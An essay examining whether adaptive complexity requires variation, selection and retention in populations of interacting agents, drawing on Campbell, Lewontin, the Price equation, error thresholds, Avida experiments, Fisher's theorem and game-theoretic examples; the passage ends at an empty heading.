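# Whether adaptation requires variation, selection and retention among many interacting agents

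## The claim and the terms it depends on

Adaptation is the process by which a system comes to fit its conditions. Biologists also use the word for the resulting feature, such as a wing or an eye. Their standard explanation is natural selection, in which organisms differ, some leave more offspring than others because of those differences, and the offspring inherit them. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have extended this explanation to learning, science, technology and markets. The strongest form of the claim is that adaptive complexity arises only where many interacting agents vary, undergo selection and pass on what worked.

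If the claim is true, an industry of rival firms could find things that no single organisation could, however carefully it learned. Training one AI model towards a fixed objective would also have limits that only a population of competing systems could get past.

### Four claims in one

People who defend or attack this idea often have different parts of it in mind, so it helps to separate and name four claims.

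- The operating claim: a system adapts only through variation, selection and retention that go on while it adapts.
- The origin claim: however a system adapts now, its machinery for adapting came from an earlier process of variation, selection and retention.
- The numbers claim: the process needs many individuals that exist at the same time.
- The interaction claim: those individuals have to affect one another, for instance by competing, trading or copying.

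The operating claim can be false even if the origin claim is true. For example, a rat's brain might learn a maze by a mechanism that involves no selection, even though natural selection built the brain. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, make this distinction between "run time", when a mechanism is working, and "set-up", when something has to put the machinery together. They accept that brains and machine learning systems do not refute the origin claim, since evolution or engineers set them up. Being many and interacting are also separate conditions, since a thousand people guessing in separate rooms do not interact.

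### Variation, selection and retention

A home baker who knows no chemistry might make one loaf every Sunday, changing something each week, perhaps the salt or the length of the rise. If the family likes the loaf better than usual, the baker replaces the old recipe in a notebook with the new one and starts from that the next Sunday. Otherwise, the old recipe stays.

Variation is the weekly changes to the recipe. Selection is the tendency of better-liked versions to last longer in the notebook because of what is different about them. Retention is the keeping of recipes in the notebook. Without the changes, the baker would make the same loaf forever. If a coin toss replaced the family's verdict, the recipe would keep changing without getting better. Without the notebook or any memory of past recipes, the baker would be guessing afresh every Sunday.

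The baker's selection is cumulative because each round starts from what earlier rounds kept. Selection that doesn't accumulate is common and much less impressive. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) gives the example of gravel on a road. Passing tyres knock the stones in random directions, but a stone that lands at the edge stays there because no tyre reaches it, so most of the gravel ends up along the edges. This selection isn't cumulative because the stones at the edge aren't a starting point for anything better.

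### From Darwin to universal Darwinism

Darwin's summary in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) was "multiply, vary, let the strongest live and the weakest die", a line Dawkins quotes in Edge's *There Is Grandeur in This View of Life*. It already involves many individuals ("multiply") and suggests rivalry among them.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, left out the multiplying. Campbell's 1960 paper on creative thought proposed that people reach new ideas by "blind variation and selective retention". The formula has three requirements, which Campbell spelled out in a passage quoted in *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*: a way of introducing variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way of preserving and reproducing the variants that pass. One person trying out one thought after another can meet all three. Campbell did not even cite Darwin, as Simonton (2022),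 in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out. The paper drew on older writers about thought and discovery, among them Alexander Bain, who published in 1855. (Darwin bought Bain's book and never read it.)

In Simonton's version, a variation is "blind" to the extent that whoever produces it does not know beforehand how useful it will be. Campbell did not use the word to mean "random". Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, gives the example of a thief who tries possible PINs for a stolen bank card. If the thief goes in order from 0000 to 9999, every try is blind even though the sequence is not random.

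Campbell's boldest statement of the claim, which Cziko quotes, made variation, selection and retention fundamental "to all increases in the fit of system to environment". One good counterexample would refute it. Campbell also had a safer argument, that going beyond existing knowledge must involve trying things without knowing in advance what will work. Cziko warned that in this form the theory risks being true by definition, in which case no evidence could count against it.

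Biologists mostly work from a different formula. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations, so that fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) is heritable.

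Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be genetic or cultural. His conditions assume a population, and the philosopher Elliott Sober later called natural selection an "intrinsically population level" process. Arthur (2026) quotes this view in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* in order to dispute it.

Lewontin considered competition for a scarce resource "not integral to the argument" for natural selection. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if they divide at different rates. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and each starts from a single cell. After five hours the flask holds 32,768 fast cells and 1,024 slow ones. The fast strain makes up 97 per cent of the total, although neither strain has taken anything from the other. The standard account of natural selection therefore doesn't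 support the claim that adaptation requires agents to interact.

In a 1983 essay, "Universal Darwinism", the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued that life anywhere in the universe would be adaptively complex, and that only Darwinian selection could explain that complexity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the essay distinguishes "one-off" selection, the survival of stable arrangements, which happens everywhere (as with the gravel), from "cumulative" selection, in which each generation builds on earlier ones and complex adaptation becomes possible.

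This is an argument by elimination. As Cziko reports it, cumulative selection is the only explanation currently available that could in principle explain adaptation, so a rival that has been overlooked could undermine the conclusion. The argument is also about origins, so it is consistent with a brain that learns by some means other than selection, provided that selection built the brain.

Bickhard and Campbell defend the origin claim on more general grounds. They reason that if a process regularly meets some requirement, it does so by luck, because something guided it in advance, or because selection eliminated the failures. Luck doesn't explain a regularity. Guidance needs an explanation too, since the guide must itself have come from luck or earlier selection, so selection is the only explanation left.

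The argument is neat, but it relies on a very broad idea of selection. The same paper treats crystal growth as a case of variation and selection, because molecules move blindly and stick only where they fit. On a reading that broad, almost any physical process that settles into a stable state qualifies, and it becomes hard to say what an adaptive mechanism with some other origin would look like. The chain of guides also has to stop somewhere. Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker*, accepts that cumulative selection needed a single-step chance event to get started.

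Cziko's position seems a reasonable place to start. Cziko eventually gives up the operating claim, that every adaptive process must itself work by selection, but keeps the origin claim, that any mechanism able to create new adapted complexity must owe its existence to earlier selection. Someone can push a blank key into a lock, read the marks the lock leaves on it, and file the key to fit, without making and rejecting other keys. Copying a program onto a second computer also gives that computer new abilities immediately, although it only moves adapted complexity from one place to another.

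### Three definitions of adaptation

Whether evidence can bear on the claim depends on what "adaptation" means. Biologists often define an adaptation as a product of natural selection. This definition is useful because it distinguishes traits that selection favoured from traits that are present for other reasons. For example, an animal may have long legs because they helped its ancestors escape predators, or merely because it descends from a founder that happened to have them.

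But that definition makes most of the claim true automatically. If adaptations are whatever natural selection produces, and natural selection by definition takes place in a varying, reproducing population, then "adaptation requires variation, selection, retention and a population" is about as informative as "bachelors are unmarried". Whether the agents must interact would still be an open question, given the bacteria in the broth. If a single organism or a machine came to fit its surroundings by some other route, we would have to call that something other than adaptation. Buckley and colleagues add that the definition replaces the thing to be explained with part of its explanation. The way an eye's parts work together needs explaining, and the number of offspring its owner left is part of the explanation.

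Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, defines an adaptation as a feature value, or a set of them, that makes a state more persistent. Persistence is the time the state takes to change by a specified amount. This definition doesn't involve reproduction or the number of individuals, so it leaves open whether one long-lived thing can adapt on its own. In Arthur's model, it can.

Read literally, the definition is broad enough to count the hardness of a quartz grain as an adaptation, because the grain outlasts the softer minerals in the same granite. The definition also partly assumes a need for selection, since selection is the tendency of some variants to last longer or leave more copies. It leaves open whether a system can reach a persistent state without retaining earlier steps, and whether reaching one requires many interacting agents.

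Buckley and colleagues define adaptation much more strictly, as a problem-solving ability that beats simple hill-climbing and improves with experience. Hill-climbing means taking whichever small step improves the result and stopping when no step does, so the climber ends on a nearby peak even if there is a far higher one elsewhere. Similarly, a ball rolls down into a nearby hollow and stops, and it will end in the same hollow each time it is released from the same spot. Buckley and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes the ball's behavior. They argue that a physical process, natural induction, meets their definition without selection either at run time or at set-up.

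Buckley and colleagues' definition of adaptation may exclude some ordinary evolution. They allow that a ball rolling downhill may be functionally equivalent to the process natural selection describes, and they acknowledge that treating adaptation as problem-solving is controversial. Under their definition, a population that only ever climbs to the nearest fitness peak would not have adapted, and I suspect few biologists would accept that.

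### Complexity as search time

The claim is about adaptive complexity, since small changes such as a slightly longer leg don't need a general theory to explain them. Arthur proposes calling an adaptation complex if blind guessing would take extremely long to find it, usually much longer than the lifetime of the system. For example, a combination lock that has L wheels with b letters on each, and opens on one phrase, takes bᴸ random guesses to open on average. With 23 wheels and the 26 letters of the alphabet, that is 26²³, or about 3.5 × 10³² guesses. At one guess a second, this would take around 10²⁵ years, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe. A guesser who could keep each correct letter as it turned up would need about ten minutes.

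If N guessers work at once, they divide the waiting time by N, but each letter added to the phrase multiplies it by 26. A billion guesses can be expected to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion guessers making a billion guesses each can be expected to find one of about twelve. Large numbers of agents therefore cannot replace retention, whatever else they contribute to adaptation.

This measure of complexity depends on how long a blind guesser would take to hit on the thing, whereas most measures count its parts or how far its description can be compressed. A row of 23 identical letters is a very simple string, but a blind guesser needs as long to hit it as to hit a line of Shakespeare of the same length. Complexity also depends on the starting point, so lengthening a limb a little is not complex, while growing two limbs from none is. For a quantity that varies smoothly, Arthur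 calls the feature "fine-tuned" if its most persistent range is very narrow. The quartz grain does not qualify, since anyone can find hard grains in a handful of crushed granite.

Unlike most real cases, the lock has a single right answer. If K combinations opened it, the expected search would shrink by a factor of K. Nobody knows K for an eye or a supply chain, so outside a model the measure can distinguish trivial cases from astronomically unlikely ones, but it rarely yields a number.

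## How variation, selection and retention work together in a population

Lewontin's three conditions are one of several short recipes for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that these recipes share a core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. They usually don't specify how much of each is needed, but the amounts matter. A population can vary, reproduce at different rates and pass on its traits fairly faithfully, yet still lose a useful variant because it isn't inherited faithfully enough.

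### A 10 per cent advantage

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 plants that live for one season and set seed without mating, 100 have unusually deep roots. An ordinary plant leaves one surviving offspring on average, and a deep-rooted plant leaves 1.1. We assume for now that every offspring has the same kind of roots as its parent. The next generation has 900 ordinary plants and 110 deep-rooted ones, so the deep-rooted share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent (110 out of 1,010).

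The same steps work for any share p and any advantage s. The variant's part of the population grows from p to p(1 + s), the rest stays at 1 − p, and the total becomes 1 + sp. Dividing gives a new share of p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), and subtracting the old share leaves the change:

Δp = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp)

Because of the factor p(1 − p), change is slow when the variant is rare or nearly universal. The deep-rooted plants take about 23 generations to go from a tenth of the population to half, and another 23 to reach nine tenths. Their share rises fastest near the halfway mark, by up to 2.4 percentage points a generation. A variant that starts as one plant in a million takes about 145 generations to reach half.

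### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before turning to evolution, found a much more general form of this result. Price (1970) published it in *Selection and Covariance*. It applies to any trait with a numerical value z, such as height:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z̄ is the average value of the trait. Each parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference between its offspring's trait value and its own. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with high trait values tend to have high fitness. E is the average over all parents. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

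In the plant example, z is 1 for deep roots and 0 for ordinary roots, so the average of z is the deep-rooted share. The average plant leaves 1.01 offspring, so w is 1.1/1.01, or 1.089, for deep-rooted plants and 0.990 for the others. The covariance is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.1089 − 0.1 = 0.0089. The transmission term is zero because offspring match their parents, so the total is 0.9 points, as before.

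Suppose that 2 per cent of the deep-rooted plants' offspring grow ordinary roots. The selection term stays the same, since the parents leave as many offspring as before. But the deep-rooted plants, which make up a tenth of the parents and have a relative fitness of 1.089, now have offspring that score, on average, 0.02 lower than their parents. The transmission term is therefore 0.1 × 1.089 × (−0.02), or −0.0022, and the share of deep-rooted plants rises by about 0.7 points instead of 0.9.

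Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. In this example, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.09, and the slope is s/(1 + sp), or 0.099. Multiplying them gives the share equation again. Variation and selection both appear in this product, which is zero if the plants don't vary or if fitness has no linear relation to their roots.

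Critics have called the Price equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner cites, compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity, true of any two generations whatever happened between them, and that it cannot be used to predict anything without the fitnesses and the pattern of inheritance. He values it as a definition of selection, and a definition is useful to someone new to the subject.

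However, the equation is an identity, so it can't be evidence that adaptation requires selection. The transmission term can be positive even without selection. If every master craftsman taught apprentices a slightly better method than the one he had learned, the average method would improve even if all masters trained the same number of apprentices, making the covariance zero. The equation separates this kind of improvement from selection, but it doesn't establish which of the two causes adaptation in any real case. Economists split an industry's productivity growth in a similar way.

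### The error threshold

With a 2 per cent loss, the deep-rooted plants never take over completely. As they spread, copying errors take away more of them in each generation, while selection adds fewer once they pass about half the population, until the losses and gains balance. In this example, that happens when their share of the population is 1 − 11μ, where μ is the fraction of offspring that lose the trait. Their share settles at 78 per cent with a 2 per cent loss, 45 per cent with a 5 per cent loss, and 1 per cent with a 9 per cent loss. Above about 9.1 per cent, they cannot spread at all, however common they are at first.

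*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains this cut-off with a "replacement rate", the number of offspring a parent leaves that still have its genotype. For the deep-rooted plants this is 1.1 × (1 − μ). When it falls below 1, the replacement rate of the ordinary plants, the deep-rooted variant declines even though the plants that carry it are still the most fertile in the field. The rate of copying error at which this happens is called the error threshold. Above it, selection can no longer preserve the advantageous variant, and the population survives but returns to having ordinary roots.

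The threshold limits complexity. Wilke (2005) recounts in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that Manfred Eigen, who was studying how self-copying molecules might have given rise to life, described it in 1971 as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate. Suppose a trait depends on L letters of the genome, one wrong letter ruins it, and copying gets each letter wrong with probability u. Then a fraction (1 − u)ᴸ of the offspring inherit the trait intact. If s is its reproductive advantage, it can spread from rarity only if (1 + s)(1 − u)ᴸ is greater than 1. With one error per thousand letters, a trait that gives a 10 per cent advantage can depend on at most about 95 letters, and one that gives its carriers ten times as many offspring as their rivals can depend on only about 2,300. Making the trait more useful therefore helps much less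 than copying it more accurately.

These figures assume that copying errors do not harm the rival. In one of Bull and colleagues' examples, the favoured type leaves three offspring and its rival two, but the favoured type loses twice as large a fraction of its offspring to mutation. They break even when the favoured type loses half its offspring and the rival loses a quarter, since each then leaves 1.5 faithful copies. If both lost the same fraction, the favoured type would keep its lead at any error rate until both died out. In a related effect called "survival of the flattest", a type that most mutations barely harm can displace a faster-reproducing type that mutations harm more, provided the mutation rate is high.

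Wilke warns against treating the threshold as a general law. Most of the theory assumes one superior sequence and a uniform background of inferior but viable ones, and Wilke cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that a threshold exists only where no mutation is lethal. This can't hold for every arrangement of fitnesses, because Bull and colleagues' model has both lethal mutations and a threshold. The dispute is about when a sharp cut-off appears, and nobody disputes that, compared with its rivals, a variant's advantage has to outweigh what it loses in copying. A bigger population does little to help, since the threshold exists even in an infinite one.

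### Taking away one part at a time

If all the plants have deep roots, or none do, p(1 − p) is zero and selection can't change the share. Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. At a share of 99 per cent, the deep-rooted plants gain less than a tenth of a percentage point per generation, and once the last ordinary plant has gone, selection can't change the roots any further until a mutation produces a new kind. Arthur gives the example of a single fruit fly, which can't adapt genetically, however useful different genes would be, because its genes are fixed for life.

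Without differences in fitness, s is zero and so is the expected change. The actual share still changes, because some plants happen to leave more offspring than others, which biologists call drift. In a population of 1,000, drift typically moves a 10 per cent share by about one percentage point in a generation. The 10 per cent advantage changes the share by as much, but drift is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A useless variant can eventually take over through drift, and the philosopher Robert Brandon has argued that drift therefore satisfies Lewontin's conditions, since the variants did leave different numbers of offspring. Arthur replies that the conditions concern the probability of surviving and reproducing, which is equal for the variants under drift. Price made the same argument in *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written around 1971 and published in 1995, twenty years after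 Price's death. Price wrote that random selection isn't selection, as any housewife would insist if she bought "Selected Eggs" and found that somebody had picked them at random. Arthur and Price have the better argument if the aim is to explain adaptation, because drift doesn't tend to fit plants to their soil.

To remove retention, suppose each seed has a 10 per cent chance of growing deep roots, whatever roots its parent had. Deep-rooted plants still leave more offspring, so the selection term is still +0.0089, but the transmission term is now −0.0089. The two cancel, so the share of deep-rooted plants stays at 10 per cent in every generation.

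Retention need not run from parent to offspring, though. Arthur discusses Joan Roughgarden's model of animals that depend on the microbes living inside them. Animals with more microbes have more young, but they shed all their microbes into a common pool, and the young acquire theirs from it at random. The young of a parent with many microbes therefore have no more than anyone else's, so Lewontin's third condition fails. Yet the average animal in one generation carries about as many microbes as the average animal in the last, and the population can build on that. Retention happens through the pool, as it did through the notebook in the baker's case.

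### Why a sieve builds nothing

Price distinguished two meanings of "selection". The older meaning is picking a subset from a set, as when a shopper takes the best seven of a dozen apples. Darwin's meaning differs because offspring are new individuals, not a subset of their parents. Price showed that the same mathematics covers both if each rejected apple is counted as a parent that left no offspring. In the apples, as in the plants, quality correlates with "fitness", so the average quality rises.

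A gardener who pulled up every ordinary plant would raise the share of deep-rooted plants from 10 to 100 per cent in an afternoon, while natural selection with a 10 per cent advantage takes about 71 generations to raise it from 10 to 99 per cent. But the weeding would not deepen any plant's roots, and a second round would achieve nothing. The philosopher Karen Neander described a more elaborate version, which Arthur takes up, in which someone pours beads of mixed sizes into a tube crossed by finer and finer meshes. The beads that reach the bottom look like the product of repeated refinement, but they were already that small when they went in.

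The tube adds no new variation between one mesh and the next. New variation matters most for traits with many parts, which are as unlikely to appear complete by chance as the phrase on the combination lock. A gardener searching a field would almost certainly never find a plant with all the parts. But if plants with the first part reproduce until the whole field has it, the second part only has to appear in one plant there.

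### Spread and origin

A well-known objection is that selection explains why a variant becomes common but not how it came to exist. Elliott Sober compared selection to a rule that admits only pupils who read at a third-grade level to a classroom. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but to explain why Sam, one of the pupils, can read, we would have to look at his own history. Likewise, one might say, selection explains why the field is full of plants with deep roots, while mutation and inheritance explain why any given plant has them.

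Neander replied that this overlooks what happens when selection is cumulative. Suppose waxy leaves help a plant only if it also has deep roots, and one seed in a million gets waxy leaves by mutation. While only one plant in a population of 1,000 has deep roots, a deep-rooted plant would produce a waxy-leaved seed about once in a million generations, on average. After selection has spread deep roots to all 1,000 plants, the expected wait is about 1,000 generations. Selection made the combination a thousand times more likely to arise, although it did not cause the mutation. The reply depends on the cycle repeating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* likewise says that one round of variation, inheritance and reproduction may explain adaptation only if the process repeats.

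Part of the objection still holds. A particular plant has waxy leaves because of the seed it grew from, and it is hard to see how the deaths of other plants could explain that. According to *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, however, people who hold Sober's view can still accept that selection explains why a type of trait arises in a population. That is enough for a theory of adaptive complexity, which has to explain how eyes came to exist at all, not why a particular animal has them.

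### The Avida experiment

If Neander is right, a complex trait should appear when selection preserves simpler steps towards it, and rarely or never when it doesn't. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using digital organisms in a system called Avida. A digital organism is a short computer program that copies itself. Its genome is a sequence of instructions of 26 kinds. Copying gets about one instruction in 400 wrong and occasionally adds or drops one. Each population had 3,600 organisms, and each new organism replaced either a neighbour or its parent.

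The organisms needed processing time to run, and they got more of it by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest function, EQU, takes two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions, "nand", does any logic by itself, and EQU needs at least five nand operations plus other instructions to move the numbers around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Harder functions brought larger rewards, from a doubling of processing speed for the easiest to a 32-fold increase for EQU. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine functions.

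The researchers ran 50 populations for about 16,000 generations each, based on the ancestor's generation time, and 23 of them evolved EQU. In all 23, the immediate parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of the simpler functions. The final step took only one or two mutations, but it built on functions that had evolved earlier. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first EQU organism had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35.

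To test whether any particular step was necessary, Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two simpler functions at a time, in all 36 combinations, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in the main experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations produced more genotypes on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. Zero out of 50 is far below 46 per cent, though it can't exclude a true success rate of a few per cent.

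Copying was just as accurate in this last set of runs, so an organism that evolved one of the simpler functions would have passed it to its offspring. But descendants that later lost the function did no worse than those that kept it, so nothing stopped mutations from eroding it. Inheritance alone therefore does not retain intermediate steps for thousands of generations. Selection must also keep removing the copies that have lost them, so retention depends partly on selection, and the two are not fully separate conditions.

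In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out one of the simpler functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had that damaged genotype, and one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. When the researchers reversed the damaging mutation, EQU disappeared. The baker went back to the old recipe after every disappointing loaf, and so could not have followed this path.

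Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had rigged the experiment by making the steps towards EQU useful. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. That is a good answer, but because the researchers chose the rewards, we can't use how often EQU evolved to estimate how often useful intermediate steps exist in nature for an eye or a wing.

Such steps can arise without anyone arranging them by difficulty. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran Avida with no extra reward for harder functions. EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations without parasites, but in 17 of the 50 that coevolved with them. A parasite could infect a host only if they had a function in common, so a host could escape infection by switching to a function the parasites lacked.

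## How optimisation differs from adaptation

Optimisation means searching a defined set of options for the one that best meets a stated objective. Natural selection can look like such a search. If it were only that, a single computer with the same objective could in principle replace a whole population.

### Four differences

Suppose a delivery firm wants the shortest round trip from its depot through ten addresses. The manager has chosen total distance as the standard. There are 1,814,400 possible loops, and a computer could list them all before it started comparing them. Comparing the loops doesn't change their lengths, and the task ends once the computer has found the shortest one.

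The field of plants differs on all four counts. Nobody chose the standard, which is just that plants with more offspring become more common. Nobody could list the options either, because mutation keeps producing new ones, and some, like the waxy leaves, only become useful after other traits have spread. The standard can change as the plants do. If deep-rooted plants drain the soil, roots that were deep enough for their ancestors may be too short for them. The process also has no end point.

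Lewontin thought the third difference was a serious difficulty for Darwinism. He argued in 1983 that the theory requires a problem to exist before its solution, whereas organisms keep changing their surroundings and so their problems. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, agree that the problems aren't fixed. They reply that an individual's contribution to the future gene pool remains the criterion throughout, and that some traits keep meeting it for a long time. Sharp eyes and fast reflexes, for example, can keep helping a predator while the climate warms. This explains how improvement can still accumulate, but an optimiser also needs a score for each option, and organisms keep changing those scores.

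As Buckley and colleagues point out, a process can count as optimisation without finding the best option, and natural selection also produces good solutions rather than optimal ones. Imperfection therefore doesn't distinguish adaptation from optimisation. Some cases also mix the two. In the main Avida experiment with digital organisms, the researchers fixed the rewards in advance, so selection worked on a stated objective. When the organisms coevolved with parasites, however, the value of a function depended on what the parasites could do.

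### When selection does climb

Selection comes closest to optimisation when each type's fitness is constant, as it was for the deep-rooted and ordinary plants. When a tenth of the plants had deep roots, the average was 1.01 offspring per plant, and a generation later about 1.0109. The rise of 0.00089 equals the variance in fitness (0.0009) divided by the average fitness (1.01). Variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it stops rising only when the plants no longer differ in fitness.

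The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a much more general version in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In sexual species, offspring inherit a mixture of genes, so Fisher used only the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. In the form for separate generations that Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives, the theorem is:

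Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄

Here W̄ is average fitness and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fisher defined the average effect of a gene variant as, roughly, the change in fitness from giving a random individual one more copy of it. Δ_F is the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in the variants' frequencies, with their average effects held constant. Price proposed this reading of the theorem in 1972. Earlier readers, including the geneticist Sewall Wright, had taken it to describe a population climbing to a peak of fitness, an interpretation Fisher disputed.

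Average effects often change, because one gene may help only in the presence of another, or a trait may help only while it is rare. Birch reports that average fitness reliably rises in models with a single gene, random mating, selection on survival alone, and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each type is. If any of these assumptions fails, the result no longer holds in general. In 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which selection lowers average fitness, because mating breaks up the gene combinations that did well.

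### The prisoner's dilemma

Average fitness can fall even without sexual reproduction. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they score 3 each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting therefore gives a player a higher score whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0).

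Now suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs, leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and pass on their strategy. If x is the share of cooperators, then on average:

- a cooperator gets 3x
- a defector gets 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x
- the whole population gets 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors score 1 + x more than cooperators, where x is the cooperators' share of the population. This lead is always positive, so cooperators decline from any starting point. The average payoff falls with them, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. Starting from 99 per cent, cooperators drop below half in nine generations and below 1 per cent in thirteen. Selection favours the higher-scoring strategy in every generation, yet it takes the population to the lowest average payoff the game allows.

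Fisher's theorem still holds here even though the average payoff falls, because it covers only the change that would occur if each type's payoff stayed fixed. When half the population cooperates, cooperators get 1.5, defectors get 3 and the average is 2.25. The variance in payoffs is 0.5625, which divided by the average gives a rise of 0.25. If cooperators and defectors had gone on getting 1.5 and 3, the average would have risen to 2.5. But cooperators are now only a third of the population, so both types meet fewer of them. Cooperators' payoff drops to 1 and defectors' to 2.33, and the average falls by 0.36.

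Price at first described the rise in the theorem as the part of the change due to natural selection, though he later had reservations. Birch rejects that description, and the example supports Birch. Selection increased the number of defectors, which lowered the payoffs, so selection caused the drop as much as the rise.

Forests have a similar problem. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours takes some of their light, but when they all grow taller, each uses more resources to grow its trunk and gets no more light than before. A forester who wanted timber or fruit might choose shorter trees. Selection among the trees can't produce that result, because taller trees shade the shorter ones in a mixed stand.

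### Does selection maximise anything?

In a population of defectors, each individual is still doing as well as it can, since switching to cooperation would cut its payoff from 1 to 0. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, therefore treat maximising individual fitness and maximising average fitness as separate subjects. Behavioural ecologists mostly need the first, because they ask which available option would give an animal the highest fitness and expect to find the animal doing that.

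Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to give this practice a mathematical foundation. His "formal Darwinism" project connects the Price equation with optimisation programmes, which economists use to describe rational choice. An optimisation programme has a set of options and a quantity to maximise, in this case an individual's expected fitness relative to the population average. Grafen asks whether there is "scope for selection", meaning that some heritable score, real or hypothetical, would be expected to change, and whether there is "potential for positive selection", meaning that some option in the set would be favoured if it were present. He proved four links:

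1. If every individual behaves optimally, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all fall equally short of the optimum, there is potential but no scope.
3. If they differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual behaves optimally.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all individuals face the same problem, and that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour, but Birch notes that they still assume fitness doesn't depend on frequency, so they don't cover the prisoner's dilemma. One proposed remedy is to treat the make-up of the population as part of the environment, but then the best option can change from one generation to the next.

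Birch's main objection is that a population with neither scope nor potential for selection need not be at a stable equilibrium, and a population at a stable equilibrium can still have scope or potential for selection. Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do best, because they resist malaria and don't have the anaemia that two copies cause. Suppose that people with no copies have 80 per cent as many surviving children as people with one copy, and people with two have 20 per cent as many. The population then settles with 64 per cent of newborns carrying no copies, 32 per cent carrying one and 4 per cent carrying two. This equilibrium is stable, although about two thirds of newborns don't have the best type. If everyone instead started with one copy, the population would be at the optimum but would leave it in one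 generation, because a quarter of the children would have no copies and another quarter would have two.

The links also hold in populations that never settle. In a biological game of rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads by beating the common type and then loses to the next, so selection never stops and nothing improves. Okasha and Paternotte add that the links would hold even if genetic constraints kept most organisms far from their best options. Ecologists therefore can't use the links to show that real organisms are less constrained than that. If the assumption that animals maximise fitness keeps producing good predictions, that success justifies it.

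Grafen's side has since conceded much of the technical case. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) defend a working principle rather than a universal theorem. They propose that organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own offspring and on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. This leads to Hamilton's rule, that selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. The simple version requires costs and benefits to be additive, meaning that helping has the same effects whatever the other party does.

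The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't add up in this way, since defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Suppose that players meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Cooperators can then spread when rare if r is above 1/3, but they can take over completely only if r is above 1/2. Between those values, whether cooperation does better depends on how many others are cooperating, so Hamilton's rule with one fixed b and c can't determine which strategy is better.

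In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) call the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise fitness an "incredibly useful approximation". They set two conditions for any quantity that selection could maximise: the organism must control it, and selection must favour genes that increase it. They argue that a rival measure, folk inclusive fitness, fails both conditions because it counts some offspring twice. For an act that reduces the actor's offspring by c and increases its full siblings' offspring by b, they calculate that the rival measure favours the act whenever b exceeds c, although selection favours it only when b exceeds 2c. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who proposed the measure, had recognised the double counting and offered a correction, which Wild and West reject.

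Birch and Okasha have the stronger argument about theorems, and Birch's proposal still leaves ecologists much to investigate. If a trait is close to the best available, the special conditions under which selection maximises fitness probably held during its evolution, and biologists can look for them. A fixed objective can therefore stand in for selection in some cases, but only after someone has checked that changes in the population didn't keep altering the fitness of the traits.

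### Organisms don't pursue fitness

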